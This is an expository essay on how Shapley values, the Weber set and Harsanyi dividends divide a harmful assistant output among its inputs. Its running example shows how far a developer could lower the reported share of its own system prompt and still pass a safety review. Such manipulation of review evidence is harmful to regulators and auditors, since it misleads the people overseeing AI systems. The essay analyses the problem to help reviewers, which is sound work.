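# Whether a developer can choose a harmless-looking feature attribution for a harmful model output: the Weber set, Harsanyi dividends and safety review

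## Explaining one output by dividing it among the inputs

A feature attribution is a list of numbers, one per input, that measures how much each input contributed to one output of a machine-learning model. It is a standard tool of explainable AI, which tries to make complicated models understandable to the people who use or oversee them. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, treat it as a division of credit or blame for a single prediction. Much of the mathematics comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how a group might divide what its members have produced together. The theory offers many ways to do this, and they can give the same input very different shares. The choice of method matters most when the output was harmful and the developer gives the attribution to a reviewer (a regulator, an auditor or an outside evaluator) as evidence of what caused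 it.

Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Shapley Values* uses the example of a model that predicts apartment prices. The model predicts €300,000 for one apartment, while its average prediction over all apartments is €310,000. The shares assigned to the apartment's features must add up to the difference, minus €10,000. One possible attribution assigns plus €30,000 to the park nearby, plus €10,000 to the floor area, nothing to being on the second floor, and minus €50,000 to a ban on cats. Shares can therefore be negative, and the total can be small because large shares cancel.

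### Why an attribution reads as a statement of cause

A reader who sees "cat ban: minus €50,000" is likely to conclude that the ban lowered the predicted price. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) argues that feature-based explanations have the semantics of causal models, which makes them easy to communicate but also easy to misinterpret. In one of its examples, a human decision-maker takes a risk assessment to mean that the feature "56+" causes the algorithm to report high risk.

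Readers can go wrong by treating an explanation of the model's output as an explanation of what happens in the world. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated the customers of a subscription service and trained a model to predict who would renew. The attribution credited bug reports with raising the predicted chance of renewal. In the simulation, reporting a bug had no effect on renewal, and running into bugs lowered it. Bug reports still predicted renewal because customers who needed the product used it more, reported more bugs and renewed more often.

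The narrower claim that an algorithm's inputs cause its output is easier to defend. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) treat inputs this way and take no position on the causal relations among the things those inputs describe. Whether a chat assistant's instructions led it to produce a harmful answer is a question of this kind, and someone can test it by deleting the instructions and running the model again. Sarpong and Commey are more cautious, arguing that most attribution methods measure associations and become causal only under assumptions that their users rarely state. But when people can rerun an assistant at will, the reruns are experiments and have a causal meaning. Even a full set of correct, undisputed reruns still does not determine a single number for each input.

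### From an output to a cooperative game

A cooperative game consists of a set of players and a value function v, which assigns a number to every coalition. A coalition is any subset of the players, including the empty set and the full set. *Feature Attribution*, Harvard lecture notes by Acharya and de Raaij (2026), uses a small parliament as an example. One party has two seats, two other parties have one seat each, and a bill needs three votes. A coalition is worth 1 if it can pass the bill and 0 if it cannot, so the large party plus either small one is worth 1, while the two small parties together are worth 0.

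For a model, the players are the inputs, and v(S) is the model's score when only the inputs in S are present. *Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) divides attribution into three decisions: which quantity to explain, which value function to use for it, and how to divide the result.

A language model's output is text, so it must be converted to a number before it can be used in a game. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, gave a model a list of a patient's symptoms and asked for the likely disease. Each symptom was a player. They scored each coalition by how closely the model's answer to a list of only those symptoms resembled its answer to the full list. For a harmful output, the natural score is the probability that the model produces it.

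The analyst also decides what counts as a player. In *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, the players come from the image and the question, while the system tokens and the answer instruction stay in place for every coalition. Inputs that stay in place in every coalition cannot receive a share. The analyst can make an input "absent" in several ways, such as by deleting it, and each gives a different value function.

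An allocation divides the total score among the inputs. It is efficient if the shares add up exactly to v(all inputs) minus v(no inputs). We subtract v(no inputs) because it may not be zero. An empty prompt is a valid prompt, as Naudot and colleagues point out, and the model will still produce some output for it. Efficiency makes the shares a division of the output rather than importance scores on an arbitrary scale.

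### The running example

Every later calculation uses this invented example. A deployed assistant gives a harmful answer with probability 0.90 when it receives four inputs: the developer's system prompt D (the instructions that precede every conversation), the user's message U, a document R that the assistant retrieved from elsewhere, and a timestamp T. An analyst runs the assistant with every combination of these inputs and records how often the harmful answer appears.

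| Inputs present | Probability of the harmful answer |
| --- | --- |
| none | 0 |
| D | 0.10 |
| U | 0.10 |
| R | 0 |
| D and U | 0.80 |
| D and R | 0.10 |
| U and R | 0.20 |
| D, U and R | 0.90 |

An input's marginal contribution to a coalition is the change in v when the input joins. T's marginal contribution is zero for every coalition, so T is a null input and these eight rows cover all sixteen coalitions.

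The system prompt and the user's message each do little alone, but together they bring the probability to 0.80. The document adds 0.10 whenever the user's message is present and nothing otherwise.

Two simple ways of scoring the inputs fail to divide the 0.90. Scoring each input by its value on its own gives 0.10, 0.10, 0 and 0, which leaves 0.70 unexplained. Scoring each input by how much the probability falls when it alone is removed from the full set gives 0.70 for D, 0.80 for U, 0.10 for R and 0 for T, which sum to 1.60. Naudot and colleagues prove that such drops need not sum to the total, using a game in which two inputs are worth 1 together and nothing apart. Removing either one lowers the value by 1, so the scores sum to 2 when there is only 1 to divide. In the assistant's case, D and U each receive full credit for an effect that needs both of them. Each drop correctly measures what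 would have happened without that input, but this is different from the input's share of the output.

### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley published the best-known division in 1953, in *A value for n-person games*. For a game with a set N of n players, the share of player i is

φᵢ(v) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The second bracket is i's marginal contribution to S. The first is a weight, equal to the probability that exactly the members of S come before i when the players arrive in a random order, with all orders equally likely. The Shapley value is therefore an average of marginal contributions.

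In the parliament, the large party adds nothing to the empty coalition, which has weight 1/3. It adds 1 to each small party alone (weight 1/6 each) and 1 to the two small parties together (weight 1/3). Its Shapley value is 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/3, or 2/3. The small parties get 1/6 each.

Four axioms single this formula out.

- Efficiency: the shares add up to v(all inputs) minus v(no inputs).
- Linearity: if one game is a weighted sum of two others, each input's share in it is the same weighted sum of its shares in those two.
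- Null input: an input whose marginal contribution to every coalition is zero gets a share of zero.
- Symmetry: if two inputs make the same marginal contribution to every coalition that contains neither of them, they get equal shares.

Shapley's own paper has three axioms because it combines efficiency and the null-input condition into one. Acharya and de Raaij find symmetry and the null-input condition easy to defend, but linearity harder.

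Sarpong and Commey outline a short proof that no other rule satisfies all four axioms. Take a game that is worth 1 when every member of some group G is present and 0 otherwise. An input outside G never changes the game's worth, so the null-input axiom gives it zero. The members of G are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal shares. Efficiency requires those shares to sum to 1, so each member gets 1 divided by the size of G. Every game in which the empty coalition is worth zero is a weighted sum of these simple games, and linearity extends the result to all of them. Without symmetry, the shares of G's members must still sum to 1, but the other three axioms don't determine each share.

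For the assistant, the Shapley values are D 0.40, U 0.45, R 0.05 and T 0, which sum to 0.90. U is slightly higher than D because the document adds to the user's message but not to the system prompt. D's 0.40 summarizes many runs under a particular rule, and nobody can observe it by running the assistant. Deleting the system prompt lowers the probability by 0.70, and Molnar's chapter warns against confusing a Shapley value with the effect of removing an input.

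### SHAP

Most people encounter the Shapley value through SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a method and software package for explaining the output of any machine-learning model. *Causal SHAP* (2025) describes it as one of the most widely used interpretability methods. Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They observed that six existing methods all gave explanations of the same form, a baseline number plus one number for each input that is present. They showed that, among explanations of this form, only the Shapley values have all three of these properties: the numbers add up to the model's output; an input missing from the original case gets nothing; and if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every coalition, that input's share does not fall. Their value function was the model's expected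 output given the inputs that are present.

The exact calculation needs the value of every coalition, which means sixteen values for four inputs and about a million for twenty. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at roughly twenty inputs. Beyond that, SHAP estimates the shares from a sample of coalitions.

Language models usually sample their answers at random, so the same coalition can score differently on two runs. The Shapley calculation adds each coalition's value in some places and subtracts it in others, and these terms cancel only if the value is the same each time. Naudot and colleagues show that efficiency can fail when the analyst draws a fresh answer each time. Storing one value per coalition and reusing it fixes the sum, but may make the model look steadier to users than it is. The running example assumes stored values.

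Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness result has helped to make the Shapley value the default, but it is unique only relative to its axioms. Il Idrissi and colleagues think that those axioms, whatever their merits for dividing a payoff among people, give little theoretical justification for dividing a prediction among inputs. They keep only efficiency, because it ties the shares to the quantity under study. They treat an allocation as a way to summarize all the coalition values in one number per input, and they encourage analysts to design allocations for their own purposes. They consider the choice of value function more consequential. Designing one's own allocation is reasonable in research, but in a safety review the person designing it may have a stake in the result.

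### What "benign-looking" means, and the question

Of the assistant's four inputs, the developer is responsible only for D, the system prompt, which the developer wrote and can change. The message came from a user and, in this example, the document came from an outside website. We call an attribution benign-looking if it gives a small share to the input the developer is responsible for. The term doesn't imply an intent to mislead, since an honest analyst could also assign D a small share. The Shapley value is not benign-looking here because it assigns D 0.40 of the 0.90, or about 44 percent.

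Suppose the developer may choose the allocation and nobody disputes the sixteen coalition values. How far D's share can fall below 0.40 then depends on which allocations the reviewer will accept.

If the shares only have to add up to 0.90, the developer can give any input any share. The developer could assign all 0.90 to the timestamp, which had no effect. Shares of −0.60 for D and 1.50 for U also add up, and they would make the system prompt look like a safeguard.

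The reviewer might instead insist on an allocation from the Weber set, which contains every allocation you can get by averaging marginal contributions over orders of arrival. The orders can have any probabilities, whereas the Shapley value makes them all equally likely.

The reviewer might instead insist on a member of the Harsanyi set. The analyst first splits the total into the parts that each coalition adds beyond what its smaller subsets account for, then shares each part among that coalition's members, using any non-negative weights that sum to one. Il Idrissi and colleagues recommend both families as sources of new attribution methods, and the Shapley value belongs to both. We must work out how small a share each family allows for D.

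## The Weber set: shares averaged over orders of arrival

If the inputs reach the assistant one at a time, we can credit each input with the change in the probability of the harmful answer when it arrives. This change is the input's marginal contribution to the inputs that arrived before it. If D comes first, then U, then R, the probability rises from 0 to 0.10, then to 0.80, then to 0.90. The shares are therefore 0.10 for D, 0.70 for U and 0.10 for R, and together they form the marginal vector of the order (D, U, R).

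The sequence is imaginary, because the assistant has all its inputs before it answers. An order only determines which coalition values the analyst subtracts from which.

The Weber set takes its name from Robert Weber, who studied averages of this kind in a 1988 chapter, *Probabilistic values for games*. For an order π, let Pᵢ(π) be the set of inputs that come before i. An allocation belongs to the Weber set if there are probabilities p(π), non-negative and summing to 1, that give every input i the share

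φᵢ = Σ p(π) × [ v(Pᵢ(π) ∪ {i}) − v(Pᵢ(π)) ]

where the sum runs over all orders. In geometric terms the Weber set is the convex hull of the marginal vectors, which means the smallest set that contains them all and also contains the straight line between any two of its points.

Four inputs can arrive in 24 orders, but the timestamp T changes nothing whenever it arrives. Removing T from an order leaves the other inputs' shares unchanged, so the six orders of the other three inputs are enough.

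| Order of arrival | D | U | R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D, U, R | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| D, R, U | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0 |
| U, D, R | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| U, R, D | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| R, D, U | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0 |
| R, U, D | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Plain average | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

Every row sums to 0.90, and it is easy to see why. If the inputs arrive in the order i₁, i₂, …, iₙ, the shares add up to

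[v(i₁) − v(∅)] + [v(i₁, i₂) − v(i₁)] + … + [v(all inputs) − v(all inputs except iₙ)]

In each row's sum, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel and leave v(all inputs) − v(∅). An average of rows with the same sum also has that sum, so every allocation in the Weber set is efficient.

The system prompt gets 0.10 in the order (D, U, R) and 0.70 in the order (U, R, D), and both figures are correct subtractions from the same table of coalition values. The difference comes from the 0.60 that D and U produce together and neither produces alone (the theory calls such a joint part a dividend). Whichever of the two arrives second gets all of it. In the same way, U and R produce 0.10 together, and the later of those two gets it. If q is the probability that U comes before D, and r the probability that U comes before R, then

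- D's share is 0.10 + 0.60q
- R's share is 0.10r
- U's share is 0.80 − 0.60q − 0.10r

With all orders equally likely, q and r are both one half and the shares are the Shapley values.

When there are many inputs, an analyst can also estimate shares by sampling orders and averaging their marginal vectors. Twenty inputs have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, but a thousand sampled orders require at most 20,000 of the roughly one million coalition values, plus the value of the empty coalition. *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and colleagues, 2025) uses this method for the Shapley value and a relative of it.

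### The shape of the set

The six orders produce only four different marginal vectors, because two pairs of rows in the table are identical. All four are corners of the Weber set, meaning that none is an average of other allocations in the set. The shares must add up to 0.90, so the shares of D and R determine the share of U, and the set can be plotted in two dimensions with D's share on one axis and R's on the other. The plotted set is a rectangle that runs from 0.10 to 0.70 for D and from 0 to 0.10 for R, with the Shapley value at its centre.

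Different orders of arrival often give the same corner of the Weber set. Dehez (2015), in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, gives an example from the law of damages, in which three wrongdoers act in sequence and add d₁, d₂ and d₃ to a victim's loss. The second does damage only if the first has acted, and the third only if both have. Again there are six orders and four distinct marginal vectors. In one vector, each wrongdoer pays for exactly the damage they added. In another, the first pays for everything, on the reasoning that there would have been no loss without them. Under the Shapley value, the first pays d₁ + d₂/2 + d₃/3, since each addition is split equally among the wrongdoers who were needed for it. The Weber set therefore includes divisions based on several recognizable ideas of responsibility, with no mathematical ranking among them.

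### How far one input's share can move

In the Weber set, an input's share can take any value from its smallest to its largest marginal contribution to any coalition it could join. The share cannot fall outside this range because it is an average of marginal contributions. It can reach both ends because, for any such coalition S, there is an order in which exactly the members of S come before the input, and putting all the probability on that order makes the share equal to the input's marginal contribution to S. Mixing an order that gives the smallest share with one that gives the largest produces every value in between.

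For the assistant, the system prompt's marginal contribution is 0.10 when it joins the empty coalition or the document alone, and 0.70 when it joins the user's message, with or without the document. Its share can therefore be anything from 0.10 to 0.70. The user's message can have a share between 0.10 and 0.80, and the document between 0 and 0.10. These shares cannot be chosen independently. The system prompt and the user's message cannot both have 0.10, because the document's share would then have to be 0.70, which is above its maximum.

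These ranges rule out some of the divisions that efficiency alone permits, including the allocation that made the system prompt look like a safeguard, whose values of −0.60 for D and 1.50 for U are far outside them. In *Shapley-like values without symmetry*, Clark and Montgomery-Smith (2018) call a rule "reasonable" if it respects these limits in every game where adding a player never lowers the value. A player would not expect less than the smallest contribution they make to any group, and an impartial observer would not expect them to get more than the largest. Clark and Montgomery-Smith prove that the reasonable rules that are also linear and efficient are exactly the mixtures of single-order rules, so the three conditions together give the Weber set.

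The lower ends of the ranges for D, U and R are 0.10, 0.10 and 0, which are the scores the inputs get on their own. The upper ends are 0.70, 0.80 and 0.10, which are the drops in probability when only that input is removed. The ranges end at these values because the assistant's game is convex, so an input contributes least to the empty coalition and most when all the other inputs are already present. In other games the extremes can occur at coalitions of any size. To be sure of finding them, the analyst must check every coalition that lacks the input. There are eight of these for four inputs and about half a million for twenty.

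If an input's marginal contribution is the same for every coalition, its range has zero length and the choice of order cannot affect its share. If this holds for all inputs, they do not interact. The value of a coalition is then v(∅) plus a fixed amount for each member, and every order gives the same marginal vector, so the Weber set is a single point. Conversely, if the Weber set is a single point, every input's range has zero length, so all marginal contributions are constant and the inputs do not interact. An analyst can therefore exploit the choice of order only where inputs interact.

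A null input such as the timestamp T is the simplest case of a constant contribution. It gets zero in every marginal vector, and therefore in every member of the Weber set, since each member is an average of marginal vectors.

### The axioms behind the set

Many authors use the term "random order value" for a rule that applies the same order probabilities to every game. The Weber set of a game contains every allocation that any such rule produces for it. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, credit Weber with the result that four axioms give exactly the random order values. Three of these, efficiency, linearity and the null-input condition, are also among the usual axioms for the Shapley value. The fourth, monotonicity, replaces symmetry and requires that no input get a negative share if adding inputs never lowers the value of any coalition. The idea,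 as *Explaining Probabilistic Models with Distributional Values* (2024) puts it, is that joining a coalition can do no harm in such a game.

A linear rule computes input i's share as a weighted sum of coalition values. For i to get zero whenever it is a null input, the weight on each coalition without i must be the negative of the weight on the same coalition with i added, so the share is a weighted sum of i's marginal contributions. In the game that is worth 1 if i is present and 0 otherwise, all other inputs are null and get zero, so efficiency gives i the whole 1. Every marginal contribution of i in this game is also 1, so the weights must sum to 1.

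Monotonicity keeps the weights from being negative. For any coalition S without i, there is a game worth 1 for every coalition that contains S and at least one further input, and 0 for all others. In this game, i contributes 1 when it joins S and nothing when it joins any other coalition. Its share equals the weight on S, which monotonicity requires to be at least zero. The weights for each input are therefore probabilities over the coalitions it might join.

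Efficiency requires the probabilities of different inputs to fit together. The value of an intermediate coalition S drops out of the total only if the probability that one of its members arrives last and completes it equals the probability that some outsider joins it next. When this holds for every intermediate S, we can build an order from the empty coalition by choosing each newcomer with the right probability given who is already there. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) states the conclusion, again from Weber, that a rule that averages marginal contributions in this way is efficient if and only if it comes from probabilities over orders. This result also explains why the drops from removing single inputs summed to 1.60. Those scores treat D, U and R as each arriving last with certainty, but only one input can arrive last in any order.

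Each axiom rules out some ways of dividing the 0.90. Splitting it equally among the four inputs is linear, efficient and monotonic, but gives the timestamp 0.225. Weighting the order (D, R, U) by 1.5 and the order (U, R, D) by −0.5 satisfies every axiom except monotonicity. D then gets −0.20, U gets 1.15 and R gets −0.05, although neither D nor R ever lowers the probability of the harmful answer.

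Linearity excludes rules whose order probabilities depend on the coalition values. Khmelnitskaya (1999), in *Marginalist and efficient values for TU games*, constructs such a rule, which mixes two orders in proportions that depend on the game. Its allocation in any one game is in the Weber set, but the rule as a whole is not a random order value. Someone who picks an order after seeing the results also produces an allocation in the Weber set, and a reviewer who sees only one game cannot tell this from a rule fixed in advance.

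Khmelnitskaya shows that, with three or more players, linearity, the axiom Acharya and de Raaij had doubts about, can be replaced by the requirement that a player's share depend only on that player's own marginal contributions. She also uses a slightly different version of monotonicity, in which a player's share must not fall if the coalitions containing that player become more valuable and the others stay the same. Together with efficiency and the null-input condition, these requirements again give exactly the random order values.

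Dropping the symmetry axiom allows many allocations instead of one. Suppose the assistant had no document, so that D and U were each worth 0.10 alone and 0.80 together. Their roles would be identical, and the Shapley value would give 0.40 to each. The other axioms permit any division from 0.10 for D and 0.70 for U to the reverse. There can be good reasons for unequal treatment, such as when one contributor has copied another, which is Lee and colleagues' motivation for giving up symmetry. But every set of order probabilities satisfies the other axioms, even one chosen for no reason.

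### Where the Shapley value sits

The first theorem in *Beyond Shapley Values*, by Il Idrissi and colleagues, states that an allocation in the Weber set is the Shapley value of a game if and only if its order probabilities are all equal. Equal probabilities are sufficient for this but not necessary.

The simplest counterexample is a game without interaction, where the Weber set is a single point and all order probabilities give the Shapley value. The assistant's game is also a counterexample, although it has interaction. If the order (D, U, R) and its reverse, (R, U, D), each have probability one half, the average of their rows is 0.40, 0.45 and 0.05. These are exactly the Shapley values, even though the other four orders have probability zero. Any order probabilities with q and r equal to one half also give the Shapley values.

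With three inputs, the claim holds if we consider all games at once, because two different sets of probabilities that give the same attribution in this game give different attributions in some other game. With four or more inputs, different sets of probabilities can give the same attributions in every game. For example, suppose the inputs are a, b, c and d, and each of the 24 orders has probability 1/24. Moving all the probability on the orders abcd and badc equally to abdc and bacd leaves two orders with probability 2/24, two with zero and the other twenty unchanged. The marginal contributions in these four orders are as follows.

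| Order | First arrival | Second arrival | Third arrival | Fourth arrival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| abcd | a joins nothing | b joins a | c joins a, b | d joins a, b, c |
| badc | b joins nothing | a joins b | d joins a, b | c joins a, b, d |
| abdc | a joins nothing | b joins a | d joins a, b | c joins a, b, d |
| bacd | b joins nothing | a joins b | c joins a, b | d joins a, b, c |

The first two rows contain the same eight events as the last two, so moving the probability leaves every input's average unchanged, whatever the coalition values are. All four orders pass through the coalition of a and b, and the move changes only how the ways of reaching it are paired with the ways of leaving it. Shares depend on the probability of each step, not on how the steps are joined. With more than four inputs, the same construction works if the additional inputs follow in a fixed order at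 the end.

Dehez attributes to Weber the result that, among random order values, the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies symmetry. Unequal order probabilities can still produce the Shapley value.

A related difficulty arises in random utility theory, which explains a person's varying choices by a probability distribution over preference orders. Peter Fishburn showed in 1998 that choice data generally do not determine this distribution, according to *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026), and later work has looked for conditions under which they do. A reviewer generally cannot tell from the shares alone which orders the analyst used, so the analyst has to state them.

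### The core

A reviewer might want a safeguard that does not refer to orders. One candidate is the core, a much older idea in cooperative game theory. When v(∅) is zero, as in the running example, the core is the set of efficient allocations that give every coalition at least its own value. When the players are people, this condition keeps the coalition stable, because a group that gets less than it could earn alone has a reason to leave. The condition also makes sense for inputs, even though they cannot leave. If the system prompt and the user's message produce the harmful answer with probability 0.80 by themselves, an attribution should assign the two together at least 0.80.

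For the assistant, D and U must each get at least 0.10, and R at least 0. For pairs, D and U together must get at least 0.80, D and R at least 0.10, and U and R at least 0.20. Because the total is 0.90, the condition on D and U limits R to at most 0.10, and the condition on U and R limits D to at most 0.70. These limits describe the same rectangle as the Weber set.

The match follows from convexity. In a convex game, a player's marginal contribution never falls when more players arrive before it. So for any order and any coalition S, the members of S get at least as much in total as they would if they arrived in the same order without outsiders, in which case their contributions would sum to v(S). Every marginal vector is therefore in the core, and so are all averages of these vectors.

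To prove the converse, let the inputs shared by any two coalitions S and T arrive first, then the rest of T, then the rest of S. In this marginal vector, the members of S get v(S ∩ T) + v(S ∪ T) − v(T). If the vector is in the core, this is at least v(S). The game is convex if that inequality holds for every S and T, so all the marginal vectors are in the core exactly when the game is convex. The Weber set contains the core in every game. *Designing entry-monotone risk-sharing pools* (2026) credits this inclusion to Weber, and the equivalence with convexity to Shapley in 1971 and Tatsuro Ichiishi in 1981.

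Outside convex games the two sets can be very different. The three-party parliament is not convex, because a small party adds 1 when it joins the large party alone and nothing once the other small party has joined. The large party and either small party are together worth 1, so a core allocation must give each of those pairs the full 1, which leaves nothing for the other small party. The core therefore contains only the allocation that gives 1 to the large party and 0 to the others. The Weber set contains every division of the 1 into non-negative shares. One of these gives everything to a single small party, which happens when the large party arrives first and that small party second. The Shapley value of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 is in the Weber set but outside the core.

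Redundant inputs in a model can also leave the core empty. Suppose an assistant retrieves two documents and either one is enough to make the harmful answer certain. An allocation in the core would have to give each document a share of at least 1, but the total to divide is only 1, so no allocation qualifies. The Weber set still contains every split between them. A reviewer therefore cannot require a core allocation for every output. In the running example, where the core is not empty, requiring one would change nothing, because the developer could still report a share of 0.10 for the system prompt.

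## Harsanyi dividends: the part of the output that has to be shared

In the Weber set, a developer can change an input's share only if that input interacts with others. Harsanyi dividends identify and measure these interactions. A coalition's dividend is the part of its value that none of its smaller subsets accounts for. The system prompt D and the user's message U are each worth 0.10 alone, but together they are worth 0.80, so the pair has a dividend of 0.60. The game theorist John Harsanyi introduced the idea in 1959 and treated dividends as amounts that each coalition distributes among its own members.

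We calculate dividends from the smallest coalitions upwards. For a non-empty coalition S,

d(S) = v(S) − v(∅) − Σ d(T)

where the sum runs over every non-empty coalition T inside S that is smaller than S.

| Coalition | Value | Dividends of its smaller subsets | Its own dividend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D | 0.10 | none | 0.10 |
| U | 0.10 | none | 0.10 |
| R | 0 | none | 0 |
| D and U | 0.80 | 0.10 + 0.10 | 0.60 |
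| D and R | 0.10 | 0.10 + 0 | 0 |
| U and R | 0.20 | 0.10 + 0 | 0.10 |
| D, U and R | 0.90 | 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.60 + 0.10 | 0 |

Every coalition that contains the timestamp T has a dividend of zero, because T never changes the value. In general, an input is null exactly when every coalition that contains it has a dividend of zero.

There is also a direct formula, which mathematicians call the Möbius transform:

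d(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T)

Here the sum runs over all subsets T of S, including S itself and the empty coalition. For D, U and R together, it is 0.90 − (0.80 + 0.10 + 0.20) + (0.10 + 0.10 + 0) − 0 = 0. The signs alternate to correct for double counting. Each single input belongs to two of the three pairs, so subtracting the pairs removes it twice, and we add it back once.

The dividends inside any coalition add up to its value minus v(∅), so the dividends determine all the coalition values, and vice versa. In their proof outline for the Shapley value, Sarpong and Commey write a game as a weighted sum of simple games, and the dividends are the weights. Computing the dividends does not require the analyst to choose how to divide them among the features.

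### What the developer can move

The dividend of a single input can only go to that input. This fixes 0.10 each for D and U. The other 0.70 of the 0.90 belongs to coalitions of two inputs, and the coalition values do not determine how to split it.

Of the 0.70, the developer can divide 0.60 only between D and U, and 0.10 only between U and R. If D takes a fraction a of the 0.60 and R takes a fraction b of the 0.10, then D's share is 0.10 + 0.60a, R's share is 0.10b and U gets the rest. Orders of arrival gave the same formulas, with a as the probability that U comes before D and b as the probability that U comes before R.

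The document, R, adds nothing unless U is present. Dehez cites a lemma that when one player contributes nothing without another, every coalition containing the first but not the second has a dividend of zero. So R can receive credit only from the dividends of coalitions that also include U. A developer therefore cannot blame the document for more than 0.10 by reassigning dividends.

### The Harsanyi set

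An allocation belongs to the Harsanyi set if it shares out every dividend among the members of its coalition using non-negative weights that sum to one. Writing λᵢ(S) for the weight of input i in coalition S, its share is

φᵢ = Σ λᵢ(S) d(S)

where the sum runs over all coalitions that contain i. The weights can differ from one coalition to the next, and an input outside a coalition gets none of that coalition's dividend. Every such allocation is efficient, because the dividends sum to v(all inputs) − v(∅) and the weights distribute each of them completely.

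Equal weights give the Shapley value, which splits each simple game equally among the members of its coalition. For the assistant, D gets 0.10 plus half of 0.60, or 0.40. U gets 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.45, and R gets 0.05.

Il Idrissi and colleagues state that an allocation in the Harsanyi set is the Shapley value if and only if all the weights are equal. As with their theorem about orders, "only if" is too strong for a single game. The coalition of D, U and R has a dividend of zero, so its weights don't affect the shares. The statement is correct for a rule that uses the same weights in every game. In the simple game on S, where S has a dividend of 1 and every other coalition has zero, the rule's shares are the weights for S. A reviewer who could apply the developer's rule to games of their choosing could therefore recover every weight. The probabilities of orders of arrival can't be recovered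 this way with four or more inputs, because different probabilities can give the same shares in every game.

The extreme allocations in the set come from giving each dividend whole to one member of its coalition. Kroupa (2019), in *On Decomposition of Solutions for Coalitional Games*, calls a rule that assigns each coalition's dividend to one member a selector, and defines the set as all averages of the allocations that selectors produce. With four inputs there are 20,736 selectors but only 24 orders of arrival. For the assistant, most selectors duplicate the allocations of others, because only two of its dividends can be divided. Each has two possible recipients, so there are four extreme allocations, which are the corners of the Weber set.

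P. L. Hammer, U. N. Peled and S. Sorensen introduced the set in 1977 and called it the "selectope". Valery Vasil'ev had studied it independently, in papers published in Russian starting in 1975.

### Why the Harsanyi set contains the Weber set

Derks, Haller and Peters (2000), in *The selectope for cooperative games*, studied the set of Harsanyi allocations as a superset of the Weber set. Dehez credits them with proving that every marginal vector (the shares produced by a single order of arrival) is a Harsanyi allocation.

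When the inputs arrive in a fixed order, each dividend can go entirely to the last member of its coalition to arrive. An input i then receives the dividend of every coalition that contains i and no input that comes later. These dividends add up to the total for all coalitions among i and its predecessors, minus the total for coalitions among the predecessors alone. The first total is the value of the predecessors with i, less v(∅), and the second is the value of the predecessors alone, less v(∅). The difference is i's marginal contribution, which is what the order assigns to it.

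In the order (U, R, D), for example, R arrives after U, so R gets the 0.10 dividend of U and R. D also arrives after U, so D gets the 0.60 dividend of U and D. The shares are 0.10 for U, 0.10 for R and 0.70 for D, as in the table of marginal vectors.

The other allocations in the Weber set are averages over orders, and for these the weight λᵢ(S) is the probability that i is the last member of S to arrive. The Harsanyi set therefore contains the Weber set in every game.

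The reverse can fail because weights need not be consistent across coalitions. Suppose that, with three inputs a, b and c, a takes the whole dividend of the pair ab, b takes that of bc, and c takes that of ca. These are acceptable Harsanyi weights. But if they described the order in which the inputs arrive, a would come after b, b after c, and c after a, which is impossible.

If weights come from orders, an input's weight cannot rise when the coalition grows, because the input is no more likely to arrive last among more inputs than among fewer. With three inputs, this condition is enough to guarantee that some order probabilities produce the weights, but with four it is not. A complete test, which Dehez traces to Vasil'ev's work of 1988, recovers the probability that i arrives when exactly the other members of T are already there, for each input i and each coalition T that contains it. The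 analyst adds up i's weights in T and in all the larger coalitions that contain T, with a minus sign whenever the number of extra members is odd. The weights come from orders exactly when none of these sums is negative.

The Harsanyi and Weber sets also differ in their axioms. The Harsanyi set follows from efficiency, linearity, the null-input condition and a requirement that shares be non-negative in games whose dividends are all non-negative. In the simple game on S, efficiency and the null-input condition make the shares of S's members sum to 1, and the non-negativity requirement then makes them valid sharing weights. Linearity carries these weights over to every game. The Weber set needs the stronger monotonicity axiom, which also requires non-negative shares in many games with some negative dividends.

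### Weighted Shapley values

Between the Shapley value and an arbitrary choice of weights there is a simpler option, which Shapley himself considered in 1953. The analyst gives each input one positive weight wᵢ and splits every dividend in proportion to the weights of the members of its coalition:

λᵢ(S) = wᵢ / (sum of the weights in S)

If D has weight 1 and U and R have weight 5 each, D gets one sixth of the 0.60, which brings its total share to 0.20. U and R each get half of their 0.10, so U's total share is 0.65 and R's is 0.05.

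Every weighted Shapley value belongs to the Weber set. Its random arrival orders are built from last to first, drawing each input from those remaining with probability proportional to its weight. In any coalition, each member therefore arrives last with probability equal to its weight divided by the coalition's total weight.

If only D has weight zero, it gets none of the 0.60 and its share is 0.10. If U and R both have weight zero, the weights don't determine how to split the 0.10 that the two share, so the analyst has to add a second set of weights for those two. If those weights give U all of the 0.10, the shares are 0.70 for D, 0.20 for U and 0 for R, which is a corner of the Weber set.

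With twenty inputs, nineteen ratios determine a weighted value, while a full system of Harsanyi weights has about 9.4 million free numbers. The restriction matters even in the damages example, where only three wrongdoers act in sequence. A court using weighted values has to keep the ratio between the first two wrongdoers' shares the same for the second and third losses. With general Harsanyi weights, it can choose the ratio separately for each loss, which Dehez thinks may describe legal judgments better.

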